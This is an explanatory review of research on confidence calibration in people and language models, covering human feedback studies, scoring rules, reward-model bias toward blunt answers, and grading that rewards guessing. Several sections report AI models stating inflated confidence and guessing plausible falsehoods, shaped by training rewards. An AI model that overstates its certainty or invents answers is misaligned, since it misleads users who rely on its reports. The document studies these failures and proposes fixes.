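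Niu and Harvey's review found that learning the results alone tends to reduce miscalibration when the questions are related, as Keren's explanation would suggest, but generally not when they are unrelated. In one experiment from 1993, Swedish participants judged which of two causes of death was more common. Those who learned after each answer whether they had been right were no longer overconfident by the fourth block of questions, while a group that got no feedback remained overconfident. In Niu and Harvey's own experiment, participants forecast inflation, and seeing the true figures made them less overconfident. The improvement remained after the feedback stopped, so the participants had learned something and were not just trying harder because they expected to see their results. More frequent feedback gave no further benefit.

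Improvement in one step suggests that people learn a simple correction, such as "state a bit less confidence than you feel". That correction is right only for people who start out overconfident. Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours, which combined quizzes and feedback with advice such as starting from very wide ranges. The analysts' ranges were too narrow before the course and better calibrated afterwards. On true-or-false statements, the analysts were underconfident before the course and more so afterwards. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made the analysts less confident but no better at telling when they were right. The study had no untrained comparison group, but mere repetition seems unlikely to have produced this pattern.

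The largest study is the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting tournament mentioned above. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. Everyone received regular Brier scores and could see a ranking. Their average confidence was 65.4%, and they were right 63.3% of the time, a gap of 2.1 points (the paper's summary gives 3%). Typical laboratory studies find a gap of about 9 points, and Tetlock's political experts averaged 12. The forecasters did worst when they claimed certainty, as only 84% of the forecasts they made at 100% came true.

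The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and to receive either an hour of training in probability or no training. The training included a warning against overconfidence and a practice quiz with feedback.

| | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
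| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

An hour of training reduced overconfidence by about two points, and the benefit lasted through the forecasting year. Moore and colleagues suspect that regular scores helped preserve it, but they did not vary the feedback, so the tournament can't show whether it helped. Forecasters with three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one. Forecasters were also well calibrated in the first month, with 59.0% confidence and 57.0% accuracy, when few questions could have closed to give them feedback. The tournament, which people often cite as evidence for feedback, is better evidence that motivated people with a little instruction can be well calibrated from the start.

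These experiments support a narrower claim than the one at the start of this section. People improve quickly when someone shows them how their confidence compares with their accuracy, but much less reliably when they see only whether they were right.

### Why text prediction should produce calibrated probabilities

Text prediction gives a network this more useful kind of feedback. The loss depends on the probability the network gave to the token that came next, so the feedback is about the network's confidence.

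Suppose that in some context token *i* comes next with true probability *pᵢ*, and the network gives it probability *qᵢ*. The expected loss is

−Σ *pᵢ* ln *qᵢ* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ* + Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*).

As with the Brier score, the network cannot change the first term on the right. The other term is never negative. To see why, use the fact that ln *x* is at most *x* − 1. This gives

Σ *pᵢ* ln(*qᵢ*/*pᵢ*) ≤ Σ (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*) = 0,

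because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Turning the fraction over reverses the sign, so the last term in the expected loss is at least zero, and it equals zero only when every *qᵢ* equals *pᵢ*. The true probabilities give the lowest expected loss.

The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. If only two tokens are possible and the more likely one has a true probability of 0.7, the expected logarithmic loss is 0.61 for a report of 0.7, 0.76 for 0.9, and 1.39 for 0.99. For a report of 1.0 it is infinite, while the expected Brier score is only 0.30.

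No real network finds the true probabilities, but a network can be calibrated without them, even if it has learned little about the text. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.9 to each of a large group of tokens, but only 80% of them turn out to come next. Lowering those probabilities to 0.8 would cut the average loss in the group from about 0.54 to 0.50, without the network learning anything more about the text. Training is good at finding simple improvements like this, so a well-trained network should have few of them left.

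Text prediction also meets Keren's conditions to a degree no human can. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which amounts to about twelve million predictions for every forecast in the Good Judgment Project. The feedback is immediate and unambiguous. When a network processes training text, it always predicts from the actual earlier tokens, which resembles Kadane and Lichtenstein's requirement that people know how earlier events turned out. It loses this advantage when it writes its own text, because the earlier tokens are then its own guesses.

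The argument is limited because the loss compares the network's probabilities with text, not with the world. If most writers who mention a popular myth repeat it, a network that predicts their words perfectly will give the myth a high probability. The argument also covers only single tokens, whereas users care about whole answers.

### How well calibrated base models are

Experiments suggest that much of the calibration extends from tokens to answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that Anthropic's larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities for the options in multiple-choice and true-or-false questions on a wide range of subjects, if the questions were suitably formatted. These models are now old, and a multiple-choice answer is a single token, the case to which the argument from the training loss applies most directly.

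In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence in open-ended answers. They asked it the same question many times, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and used the share in the largest group as its confidence. If 70 of 100 answers are some version of "Paris", the confidence is 70%. By this measure, base models were well calibrated on question answering, although nothing in their training had dealt with the meaning of whole answers.

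Their explanation extends the argument about simple improvements. If a model can roughly predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing, correcting a mismatch between that distribution and the truth is an easy way to lower the loss, so training should already have corrected it. The correction is no longer easy if the model has to reason at length before it can predict its answer. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for direct answers and worse calibration after step-by-step reasoning, and both appeared in the experiments. Post-training with reinforcement learning also damaged this kind of calibration in the experiments.

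This is good evidence for the feedback view as applied to models, because the theory made predictions that could have failed. But it covers only confidence that a researcher measures from repeated answers or token probabilities, and does not show that a base model would write an accurate percentage if asked for one. The text a base model learns from contains many overconfident claims to be "99% sure", and a model that predicts this text well will reproduce the overconfidence.

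### What preference training leaves out

Preference training provides a different kind of feedback. Suppose a judge compares two replies, one given with 90% confidence and the other with 60%. The model can't learn from the judge's choice how often its 90% answers are right, because nobody collects those answers and counts the correct ones. A judge who doesn't know the correct answer also can't tell whether the confidence in this particular case was justified.

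Preference comparisons can still provide some information about calibration. A judge who checks the facts may dislike a confident mistake more than a hesitant one, and over many comparisons that would discourage false certainty. But this effect depends on the judge's knowledge and taste. In Hogarth's terms, preference training is a wicked environment for learning calibration, because the feedback is plentiful but mostly concerns other qualities of the response.

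### Models trained on forecasts with known outcomes

If missing feedback is the problem, developers should be able to fix it by training models on questions whose answers arrive later, much as weather forecasters learn. Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) tried this in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*. Two small models, with 14 billion parameters each, wrote pairs of forecasts with their reasoning for events that happened after the models' training data ended. The researchers then used DPO to train the models to prefer the forecast closer to the actual outcome. The trained models were 7% to 10% more accurate than the original models. They were also more accurate than control models trained the same way on shuffled outcomes, so the benefit came from the outcomes and not just from practice at writing forecasts.

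The method is a form of preference training, so it shows that such training can carry information about outcomes if the judge has it. But choosing the forecast closer to the outcome is a poor way to teach calibration. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.95 is closer than a forecast of 0.7 whenever the event happens, so the overconfident forecast wins 70% of the comparisons and the training would favor it.

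A later paper from the same group, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), rewarded a 14-billion-parameter model according to the Brier score of its forecasts. With seven forecasts combined for each question, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.193, compared with 0.25 for a forecaster who always says 50%, and an expected calibration error of 0.042. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of o1, a much larger OpenAI model, and its calibration was significantly better. Combining forecasts alone usually improves calibration, because it removes some of the extreme values, so training may not be the only reason the model was well calibrated. The result is still consistent with the feedback view.

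### Why feedback on answers does not correct confidence

One objection to this view is that reinforcement learning with a correctness-only reward tends to make models more overconfident. This training gives feedback after every attempt, the feedback is usually right, and a model may receive it millions of times. By Keren's conditions, it should produce excellent calibration.

A defender of the feedback view can reply that this feedback depends on the answer and not the confidence. If two attempts give the same answer, one with 60% confidence and the other with 99%, both get the same reward, whether the answer is right or wrong. The human experiments support this reply, since Benson and Önkal's football forecasters learned little from results alone, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees improved without ever seeing a correct answer. The model gets even less information than the football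 forecasters, who could at least compare their probabilities with the results.

The reply explains why the reward fails to correct overconfidence, but not why overconfidence grows. For that, consider a question on which the available evidence favors answer A with a probability of 0.7 and answer B with a probability of 0.3. A model trained to predict text would ideally give A 70% of the time. Under a correctness-only reward, a model that gives A a share *q* of the time earns on average

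0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*,

which is highest when *q* is 1. The best policy is to answer A every time. Anyone who then measured the model's confidence by how often it repeats an answer would get 100%, although the answer is right only 70% of the time. Training rarely goes that far, but it pushes in that direction. This applies to token probabilities and repeated answers, and it leaves open what happens to a percentage that the model writes out.

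Part of the explanation is what the reward reinforces. With people, researchers can separate the information in feedback from the incentive, as Niu and Harvey did by withdrawing the feedback and finding that the improvement remained. They can't do this in the same way in reinforcement learning, because the reward is the only feedback the model gets, so telling a model that it was overconfident is the same operation as penalizing it for overconfidence.

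## The view that incentives make the difference

On the incentive view, people state whatever level of confidence serves them best. A forecaster whose employer keeps Brier scores does best by giving honest probabilities. A consultant may know just as well how often she is wrong, but if her clients like certainty, she does best by sounding certain. The incentive view could explain why the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project were well calibrated in their first month, which the feedback view could not. They had not yet had much feedback, but they were already competing for good Brier scores.

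The view applies easily to language models, because training makes highly rewarded replies more likely. If the reward depends on how confident a reply sounds, or on whether the model answers at all, training will change how confident the model sounds or how often it answers, even when its accuracy doesn't justify the change.

### Advisers who compete for customers

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran three experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice. In the first, advisers competed for customers. In the second, each customer had only one adviser. The advisers were overconfident in both, and overconfidence helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they had rivals. In the third, competition increased overconfidence even when some advisers were better than others.

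Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a press account of Moore's adviser experiments, describes a market in which customers had to guess weights and could buy advice. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was but not the adviser's answer. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. This escalation disappeared when customers could only take or leave a single adviser's advice. In later rounds customers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

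Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (to a Fault)*, found that advisers expressed more overconfidence than people who made judgments in private, and continued to do so even after the people they advised had punished them for it. The advisers exaggerated beyond what they privately believed when others would be assessing their competence and they stood to gain from looking competent. So people may exaggerate because they expect to benefit, even when they don't.

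Incentives can also affect what people believe. In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) rewarded some participants for accurate beliefs about their own test performance and others for convincing a group that they had done well. Participants overestimated their performance more when they expected to have to persuade others, and they looked for information in ways likely to bring good news.

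How much an adviser gains by exaggerating their confidence depends on the audience. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, confident advisers who proved inaccurate got low credibility ratings. But when information about accuracy was unavailable or costly, people trusted the more confident adviser, and they were less likely to check confident advice. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that reflective people tend to see very high confidence as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seems certain. Forecasters can look more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more between predictions. The incentive view therefore predicts the most overconfidence where the audience can't check the answer and doesn't think hard about how confident the adviser sounds.

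### Forecasters who exaggerate the chance of rain

Forecasters at The Weather Channel, a commercial television network and website, find out within a day whether it rained, just as those at the US National Weather Service do, but they also have an audience to keep. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected about 169,000 of the channel's rain forecasts for 42 US locations over 14 months. When the forecast gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

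Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) reports that the company exaggerated low chances of rain on purpose. Viewers tend to treat a 5% chance as no chance and are annoyed when it rains, so a forecaster who wants to avoid complaints has a reason to say 20%.

Overstating a small chance is underconfidence, as in the pneumonia example. These forecasts implied 80% confidence in dry weather, but it stayed dry 94.5% of the time. Silver also describes local television stations that often gave a 100% chance of rain when it rained only about 70% of the time, which is overconfidence. Overstating the chance of rain to avoid blame for unexpected rain can therefore produce either error, depending on whether rain is more likely than not.

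This is a problem for the feedback view, because quick and clear results did not make these forecasts calibrated. But incentives may not be the whole explanation. Bickel and Kim point out that the forecasters changed the description of the weather, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then adjusted the probability to match. That could push low probabilities up without anyone intending it. Bickel and Kim learned about the procedure from Bruce Rose, a meteorologist at the company, and Silver quotes Rose on the deliberate exaggeration, so both causes probably contributed.

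Some media forecasters make the opposite error and underestimate the chance of rain. Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997), in *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, found this in two forecasters they followed in Oklahoma City for 14 months. When the two gave a 0% chance, it rained about 12% of the time. They forecast 0% more often for days further ahead, when they should have moved towards the seasonal average. In one forecaster's seven-day forecasts, it rained more often after a forecast of 0% (20.0% of the time) than after a forecast of 20% (18.8%).

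An incentive might explain this too, since a firm "no rain" may look more expert than a week of 20% forecasts. But if an incentive can account for any error after the fact, the view explains very little. The same problem affects David Mandel's explanation in Policy Options for why Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident, which he attributes to the pressure of being accountable for important judgments. His explanation is plausible, but the study did not vary that pressure. The adviser experiments are better evidence because the researchers changed the incentive and confidence changed with it.

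### What human approval rewards

In preference training, the audience is the person or model that compares replies, and it often can't check the answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), an early study of how such judges treat doubt, searched four preference data sets for expressions of certainty and uncertainty. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Emphatic expressions such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). So the raters marked down doubt a little, but they didn't favor emphatic confidence.

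A preference for plain statements can still make a model sound too sure. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on a plain statement nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on an emphatic one. The difference in the data sets is small, though, and it doesn't prove that raters object to doubt itself, because replies that express doubt may be worse in other ways.

The researchers also tested a reward model trained on these data sets. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86. In the standard form of reward model, the gap of 5.9 between plain and uncertain wording corresponds to a probability of more than 99% that the plain wording is preferred. The reward model therefore seems to have turned a slight human bias into a very strong one. The exact figures need some caution, because the test replies were only openings such as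 "I think it's", with no answer after them.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, did a similar test with stated confidence. They took pairs of replies, one better and one worse, from a standard test of reward models and added a confidence rating to the end of every reply. When two copies of the same reply differed only in the rating, the reward models consistently scored the copy with a high rating (7 to 10) above the copy with a low one (0 to 3). This is reasonable for the better replies, but it also happened with the worse ones. When the worse replies had high ratings and the better replies had low ones, the reward models scored the worse reply higher much more often than they had without ratings.

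These results concern the reward, but a biased reward might still have little effect on the assistant. Leng and colleagues also provide some evidence on this. They used PPO, a common RLHF algorithm, to train Llama3-8B, a small open model, twice with the same unmodified reward model. In one run, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked the model to rate its confidence, so its ratings affected its reward. In the other run, no prompts asked for a rating.

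When the ratings affected the reward, they became less accurate. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the expected calibration error was 0.22 with ratings in training and 0.17 without them. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it was 0.55 with them and 0.43 without. The AUROC on CommonsenseQA was 0.51 instead of 0.58, so the ratings hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But for a second model, Mistral-7B, the differences were smaller and went in both directions. The design was similar to that of the adviser experiments, since the main change was whether confidence could earn a reward.

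The comparison of models before and after ordinary preference training is less clear. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but their own results for Llama3-8B show a lower calibration error after PPO in most of the comparisons. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 when the model reasoned step by step, because accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If all the error was overconfidence, the model's average stated confidence was already above 98% before preference training and rose to more than 99% afterwards. It had almost no room to become more confident, so a rise in accuracy was bound to make it look better calibrated.

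More recent reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the top model in a prominent ranking. They compared answers of the form "The answer is X" with the same answers prefaced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five models significantly favored the blunt version of a wrong answer over the hedged version. Hedging only the right answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it by 22.6% on average.

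Fein and colleagues accept that a blunt right answer should score higher than a hedged right answer, since the hedge makes it less useful. But a hedged wrong answer should score higher than a blunt wrong one, and any right answer should score higher than both. Some reward models were worse at this than others. When the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to right and wrong answers, the correlation between the confidence level a reward model favored and whether its own choice was correct ranged from almost zero to 0.35. So at least some of them reward confidence partly according to whether it is justified.

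### Repairing the reward model

Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs. One gives the reward model further training on pairs that differ only in stated confidence. It learns to score a better reply higher when the reply claims high confidence, and a worse reply higher when the reply claims low confidence. The other repair leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence rating, scores the reply without it, and compares the score with a running average of past scores. It then adds a bonus of

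2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5),

where confidence runs from 0 to 1. A reply that scores 1 point above the average gains 0.8 if the model stated a confidence of 0.9, and loses 0.8 if it stated 0.1. For a reply that scores 1 point below the average, the signs are reversed.

On CommonsenseQA, without step-by-step reasoning, the first repair reduced Llama3-8B's calibration error from 0.17 to 0.12, and the second reduced it to 0.05. Accuracy stayed about the same, and so did scores on two tests of general chat quality. But the model's ratings on CommonsenseQA got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC was 0.58 with ordinary PPO, 0.56 with the first repair and 0.58 with the second).

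Both repairs can be used without known answers, but they reward confidence in replies that score well, and those replies may not be true. The bonus in the second repair is also not a proper scoring rule. It changes linearly with stated confidence, so a model that fully optimized it would state 1 for any reply it expected to score above average and 0 for any other. The plain distance between report and outcome, described earlier, has the same flaw.

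Fein and colleagues instead changed the reward model's internal calculation. They recorded the model's internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, and treated the average difference as the direction representing hedging. They then removed the activity's component along that direction before the model computed its score. After the change, the reward models favored hedged wording on questions they would otherwise get wrong, and still favored direct wording on questions they got right. Their average accuracy on a general test was 70.1% both before and after.

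The same method worked less reliably on the "low", "medium" and "high" labels. At full strength, it raised the correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, apparently because it removed useful information along with the bias. The researchers did not train an assistant with the repaired reward models, so it is unclear how much the assistant's own confidence would improve.

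### Grading that pays for guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examine a different incentive, the way developers grade models. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible false statement. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

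If grading works like a correctness-only reward, a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns an average of 0.3 points, while abstaining earns 0.

When a test counts only correct answers, a model that guesses can outrank an equally knowledgeable model that abstains. Two models might both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first abstains on those 40 and scores 60, while the second guesses and can expect to score 72, with 28 wrong answers. A developer who looks only at the score will prefer the second model.

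Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers that depends on a confidence threshold t. A right answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0, but a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive when p is greater than t and negative when p is less than t, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above the threshold. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the 30% guess has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) In the example above, the model that abstains still scores 60, while the model that guesses can expect 72 − 28 × 3 = −12.

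A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. The rule is equivalent to Moon's, in which an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0, because subtracting t from each of Moon's scores and dividing by 1 − t gives the same values.

Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the threshold, as in some school exams that penalize wrong answers. Without it, a model has no information about how cautious to be, and no single policy is best for every user. Several groups have since used penalties of this kind as training rewards, for example in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026).

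Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks to find out how common the incentive to guess is. Nine grade every answer as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a reply that contains errors. Developers also have little public reason to improve calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the technical reports for nine recent model families and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

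The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from grading. A benchmark affects a model indirectly, when developers keep the training methods that raise the model's score. A reward based only on correctness applies the same grading rule directly during training. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different grading rules, so their argument shows which behavior the rules favor, but not how strongly real models respond.

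The argument also explains over-assertiveness better than overconfidence. Grading only the final answer rewards a model for answering, but does not reward it for claiming more confidence than it has.

Another limit is that the incentive to guess can be tiny. In the birthday example, a random guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so the expected gain from guessing is less than 0.003 points. In the basic form of GRPO, a model learns from a question only if some of its attempts earn more than others. Eight random guesses will all be wrong about 98% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from the question. So training that rewards only correctness does almost nothing to encourage or discourage inventing birthdays.

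The habit of guessing birthdays must then come from somewhere else. Kalai and colleagues argue that learning to predict text already produces wrong birthdays, because birthdays follow no pattern that a network could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Training that rewards only correct answers may also teach a general habit of guessing on questions with better odds, such as multiple-choice questions with four options, and the model may then guess on birthdays too.

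### What incentives leave unexplained

People are often overconfident even when they have nothing to gain from it, as Tetlock's anonymous political experts were. Paying the Warsaw bridge players for accurate estimates made no detectable difference, presumably because they didn't know their estimates were too extreme. An incentive to be accurate can't help much if people can't tell how often their judgments are wrong, or which ones.

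The same limit applies to models. If a model has no information that separates its right answers from its wrong ones, a reward based on the Brier score can remove its overconfidence but can't make it more confident in the right answers than in the wrong ones.

Rewards in post-training also cannot explain all of the error in models' stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked six open models and their base versions how likely each option in a multiple-choice question was to be right. When the models answered with a percentage, the expected calibration error averaged about 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained models in their usual chat format. So a large part of the error was present before anyone rewarded the models for pleasing raters or passing tests.

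The comparison is rough because the researchers asked about all four options in turn, so three of every four answers were wrong, which makes these errors larger than the usual ones. Base models also don't follow requests for a percentage very well. But the result fits the earlier point that base models imitate the overconfident claims in their training text.

The paper also reports that models stated about 18 points more confidence in the same answer when the prompt presented it as the model's rather than the user's. Preference training could cause this, because it rewards confidence only in the model's own replies. But a user who asks how likely their own answer is to be right may seem unsure of it, which would give a model some reason to be less confident. Measuring the gap before and after preference training would help separate these explanations.

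### Telling approval and grading apart

Approval and grading both push models to sound surer or answer more often, so seeing this effect after post-training doesn't show which is responsible. But a biased reward model scores a hedged answer lower than a blunt one with the same content, while a correctness-only reward gives the same credit to any answer that turns out to be right, whether or not it is hedged.

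If overconfidence comes mainly from rewarding answers that judges approve of, firm wording and high stated confidence should appear during preference training, mostly on questions where the judge can't check the answer. If it comes mainly from how answers are graded, models should abstain less often as they go through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, especially when a guess has a fair chance of being right. Researchers can begin to test these predictions on published intermediate versions of models, but the training data also changes at each stage, so differences between versions may not be due to incentives.

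A better test would train four copies of one model on the same prompts, two with an ordinary reward model and two with a repaired one. Only one copy in each pair would lose points for wrong answers on checkable questions. If approval causes the firm wording, the repaired reward model should reduce it with or without the penalty. If grading causes the guessing, the penalty should increase abstention even with the ordinary reward model. The researchers would have to measure wording, stated confidence and abstention separately, since each can change independently.

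Even this test could be hard to interpret, because a reward model that gives lower scores to hedged answers probably does the same to "I don't know". Training for approval could then reduce abstention even if grading had no effect, so a drop in abstention alone would not identify the cause.

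## The view that difficulty and noise explain most of it

A third view attributes overconfidence to noisy judgment and hard questions rather than to missing feedback or bad incentives. People can judge only roughly how likely they are to be right, so their confidence follows their accuracy loosely. As a result, the same person will look overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one.

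Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. Juslin, Winman and Olsson's *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000) says that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff drew attention to it in 1977. On questions with two possible answers, people were overconfident if they got fewer than about 75% right and underconfident if they got more.

Suppose someone's average confidence on a test is always 40% plus half of their accuracy. If they get 60% right, their confidence is 70%, and they are overconfident by 10 points. If they get 95% right, it is 87.5%, and they are underconfident by 7.5. More generally, if confidence is a + b × accuracy, then

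overconfidence = a − (1 − b) × accuracy.

When b is less than 1, overconfidence falls as accuracy rises. It reaches zero at an accuracy of a/(1 − b), which is 80% in the example. b describes how sensitive confidence is to difficulty, while a raises or lowers confidence on every test. The view is mainly an explanation of why b is less than 1.

### How random error produces both biases

*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) tried to resolve a contradiction between two lines of research. When psychologists started from the true probability of an event and looked at the probabilities people gave, they found people too cautious. When they started from the probabilities people gave and looked at how often people were right, they found them overconfident. Erev and colleagues reanalyzed three studies and got both results from the same data. They then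 reproduced both with a model in which people's stated probabilities are their true judgments plus random error.

To see how this can happen, suppose a woman's private probabilities are exactly right, and each is equally likely to be 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100%. The probabilities she states are 10 points too high half the time and 10 points too low the other half, except that she never states one below 50% or above 100%.

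When she is privately certain, she says 100% half the time and 90% the other half. She gets all of these questions right but averages only 95% confidence, so she looks underconfident. But of the answers to which she gave 100%, half come from questions where she was privately certain and half from questions where her private probability was 90%. Only 95% of these answers are right, so she looks overconfident. Over the whole test, her average confidence and her accuracy are both 75%.

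The hard-easy effect also appears. On the hardest questions, her private probability is 50% and errors can only raise the probability she reports, so she reports 55% on average. On the easiest questions, errors can only lower the probability she reports.

### How much of the human effect is real

Juslin and colleagues argue that psychologists have often mistaken such effects for a bias in thinking. Besides errors at the ends of the scale, they point to how overconfidence is calculated. It is average confidence minus accuracy, so bad luck that lowers accuracy raises measured overconfidence by the same amount. A perfectly calibrated person who is 75% confident on each of 20 questions should expect to get 15 right. If they happen to get 13, they will look overconfident by 10 percentage points.

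In the researchers' own data, each 10-point rise in accuracy went with a 6.3-point fall in overconfidence. After they corrected for both problems, the fall was only 2.0 points, with a margin of error of ±2.7, so there may be no real effect.

The researchers also attribute overconfidence to quiz writers' preference for tricky questions. They compared 95 results from ordinary quizzes with 35 from questions drawn at random from a defined set, such as all the countries in the world. Average confidence was 73% in both groups. Accuracy was 64% on the ordinary quizzes and 72% on the random questions, so overconfidence was 9 points and 1 point, respectively. Among harder tests matched at 65% accuracy, overconfidence was 10 points on the ordinary quizzes and 5 points on the random questions, so the choice of questions mattered even when difficulty was the same.

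These were general-knowledge questions for people with no special expertise, and the argument doesn't transfer easily to every profession. The finance executives, for example, forecast the same stock index every quarter, so nobody was picking trick questions for them. Harvey (1997) also notes that some overconfidence seems to remain even with properly chosen questions, and that people who explain overconfidence by random error seem to use the word to mean something different from what psychologists had set out to explain.

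Whatever its cause, the hard-easy effect is weak evidence for any theory of confidence. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, proves that it appears across a series of tests whenever

(standard deviation of confidence) × (correlation of confidence with accuracy) < (standard deviation of accuracy).

Overconfidence tends to be lower on tests with higher accuracy whenever average confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does, because a correlation can't be more than 1. Confidence varies less than accuracy for a student who clicks through the experiment without reading the questions, but also for a judge who is perfectly calibrated on every question, because luck adds variation to accuracy. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) argues that even rational people should be expected to miss perfect calibration, so researchers should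 work out by how much before they call anyone biased.

A better test is to hold difficulty and accuracy fixed and see whether overconfidence still differs. Another is to look for overconfidence on fairly easy questions, where random error should produce underconfidence. Juslin and colleagues found no study in which people were significantly overconfident on randomly chosen two-option questions while getting more than 75% right.

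### Not knowing what one is missing

Random error doesn't generally favor overconfidence, but Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, offers a reason why judgment might. There are usually too many ways to be wrong to consider them all, and people neglect the ones they haven't thought of. A builder who estimates when a house will be finished may allow for bad weather but not for a supplier going bankrupt. No thinking system has a list of the things it doesn't know, and Moore means the argument to apply to all such systems.

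If the theory is right, people should become less overconfident when they think about what they might be missing, and experiments have found that they do. But the theory can't explain underconfidence. The Canadian intelligence analysts were more underconfident on harder questions, which is a problem for both this theory and the usual hard-easy pattern.

### Eleven language models

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, including Moore, looked for the hard-easy effect in 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, since surpassed by newer ones (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 2026). The models answered questions from six sets and stated the probability that each answer was right. On average they were 88% confident and 79% accurate.

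That 9-point gap depends heavily on the mix of questions. Averaging the 11 models' results on five of the sets gives the following figures.

| Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science trivia (SciQ) | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| Reading comprehension (SAT) | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 82% | 92% | 10 |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT) | 59% | 84% | 25 |
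| Judging supplied answers, half of them false (HaluEval) | 52% | 69% | 17 |

A researcher who used only the first two sets would have concluded that language models are underconfident. But the sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so the researchers built another set, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes.

A typical LifeEval question is how old an American man will be when he dies, given that he has lived to at least 25. The model gives an age and the probability that this age is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. If it answers 78 with a margin of 5 years, its score is the share of such men who die between 73 and 83, according to US government life tables. Because the score is a calculated probability and not a count of right answers, luck can't create a hard-easy effect here.

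With a margin of one year, the models averaged 34.2% confidence, and the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they averaged 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. On a straight line through these two points, confidence equals about 29% plus 0.56 times accuracy, which is close to the invented formula above. So the models' confidence changed with difficulty, but only a little more than half as much as it should have.

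### Models with the same accuracy and different confidence

These averages fit the difficulty view well, but the results for individual models do not. Michael and colleagues divided the models into five "reasoning" models, which developers market as working through a problem before answering, and six "chat" models. The two groups were almost equally accurate on LifeEval but differed in confidence.

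| LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
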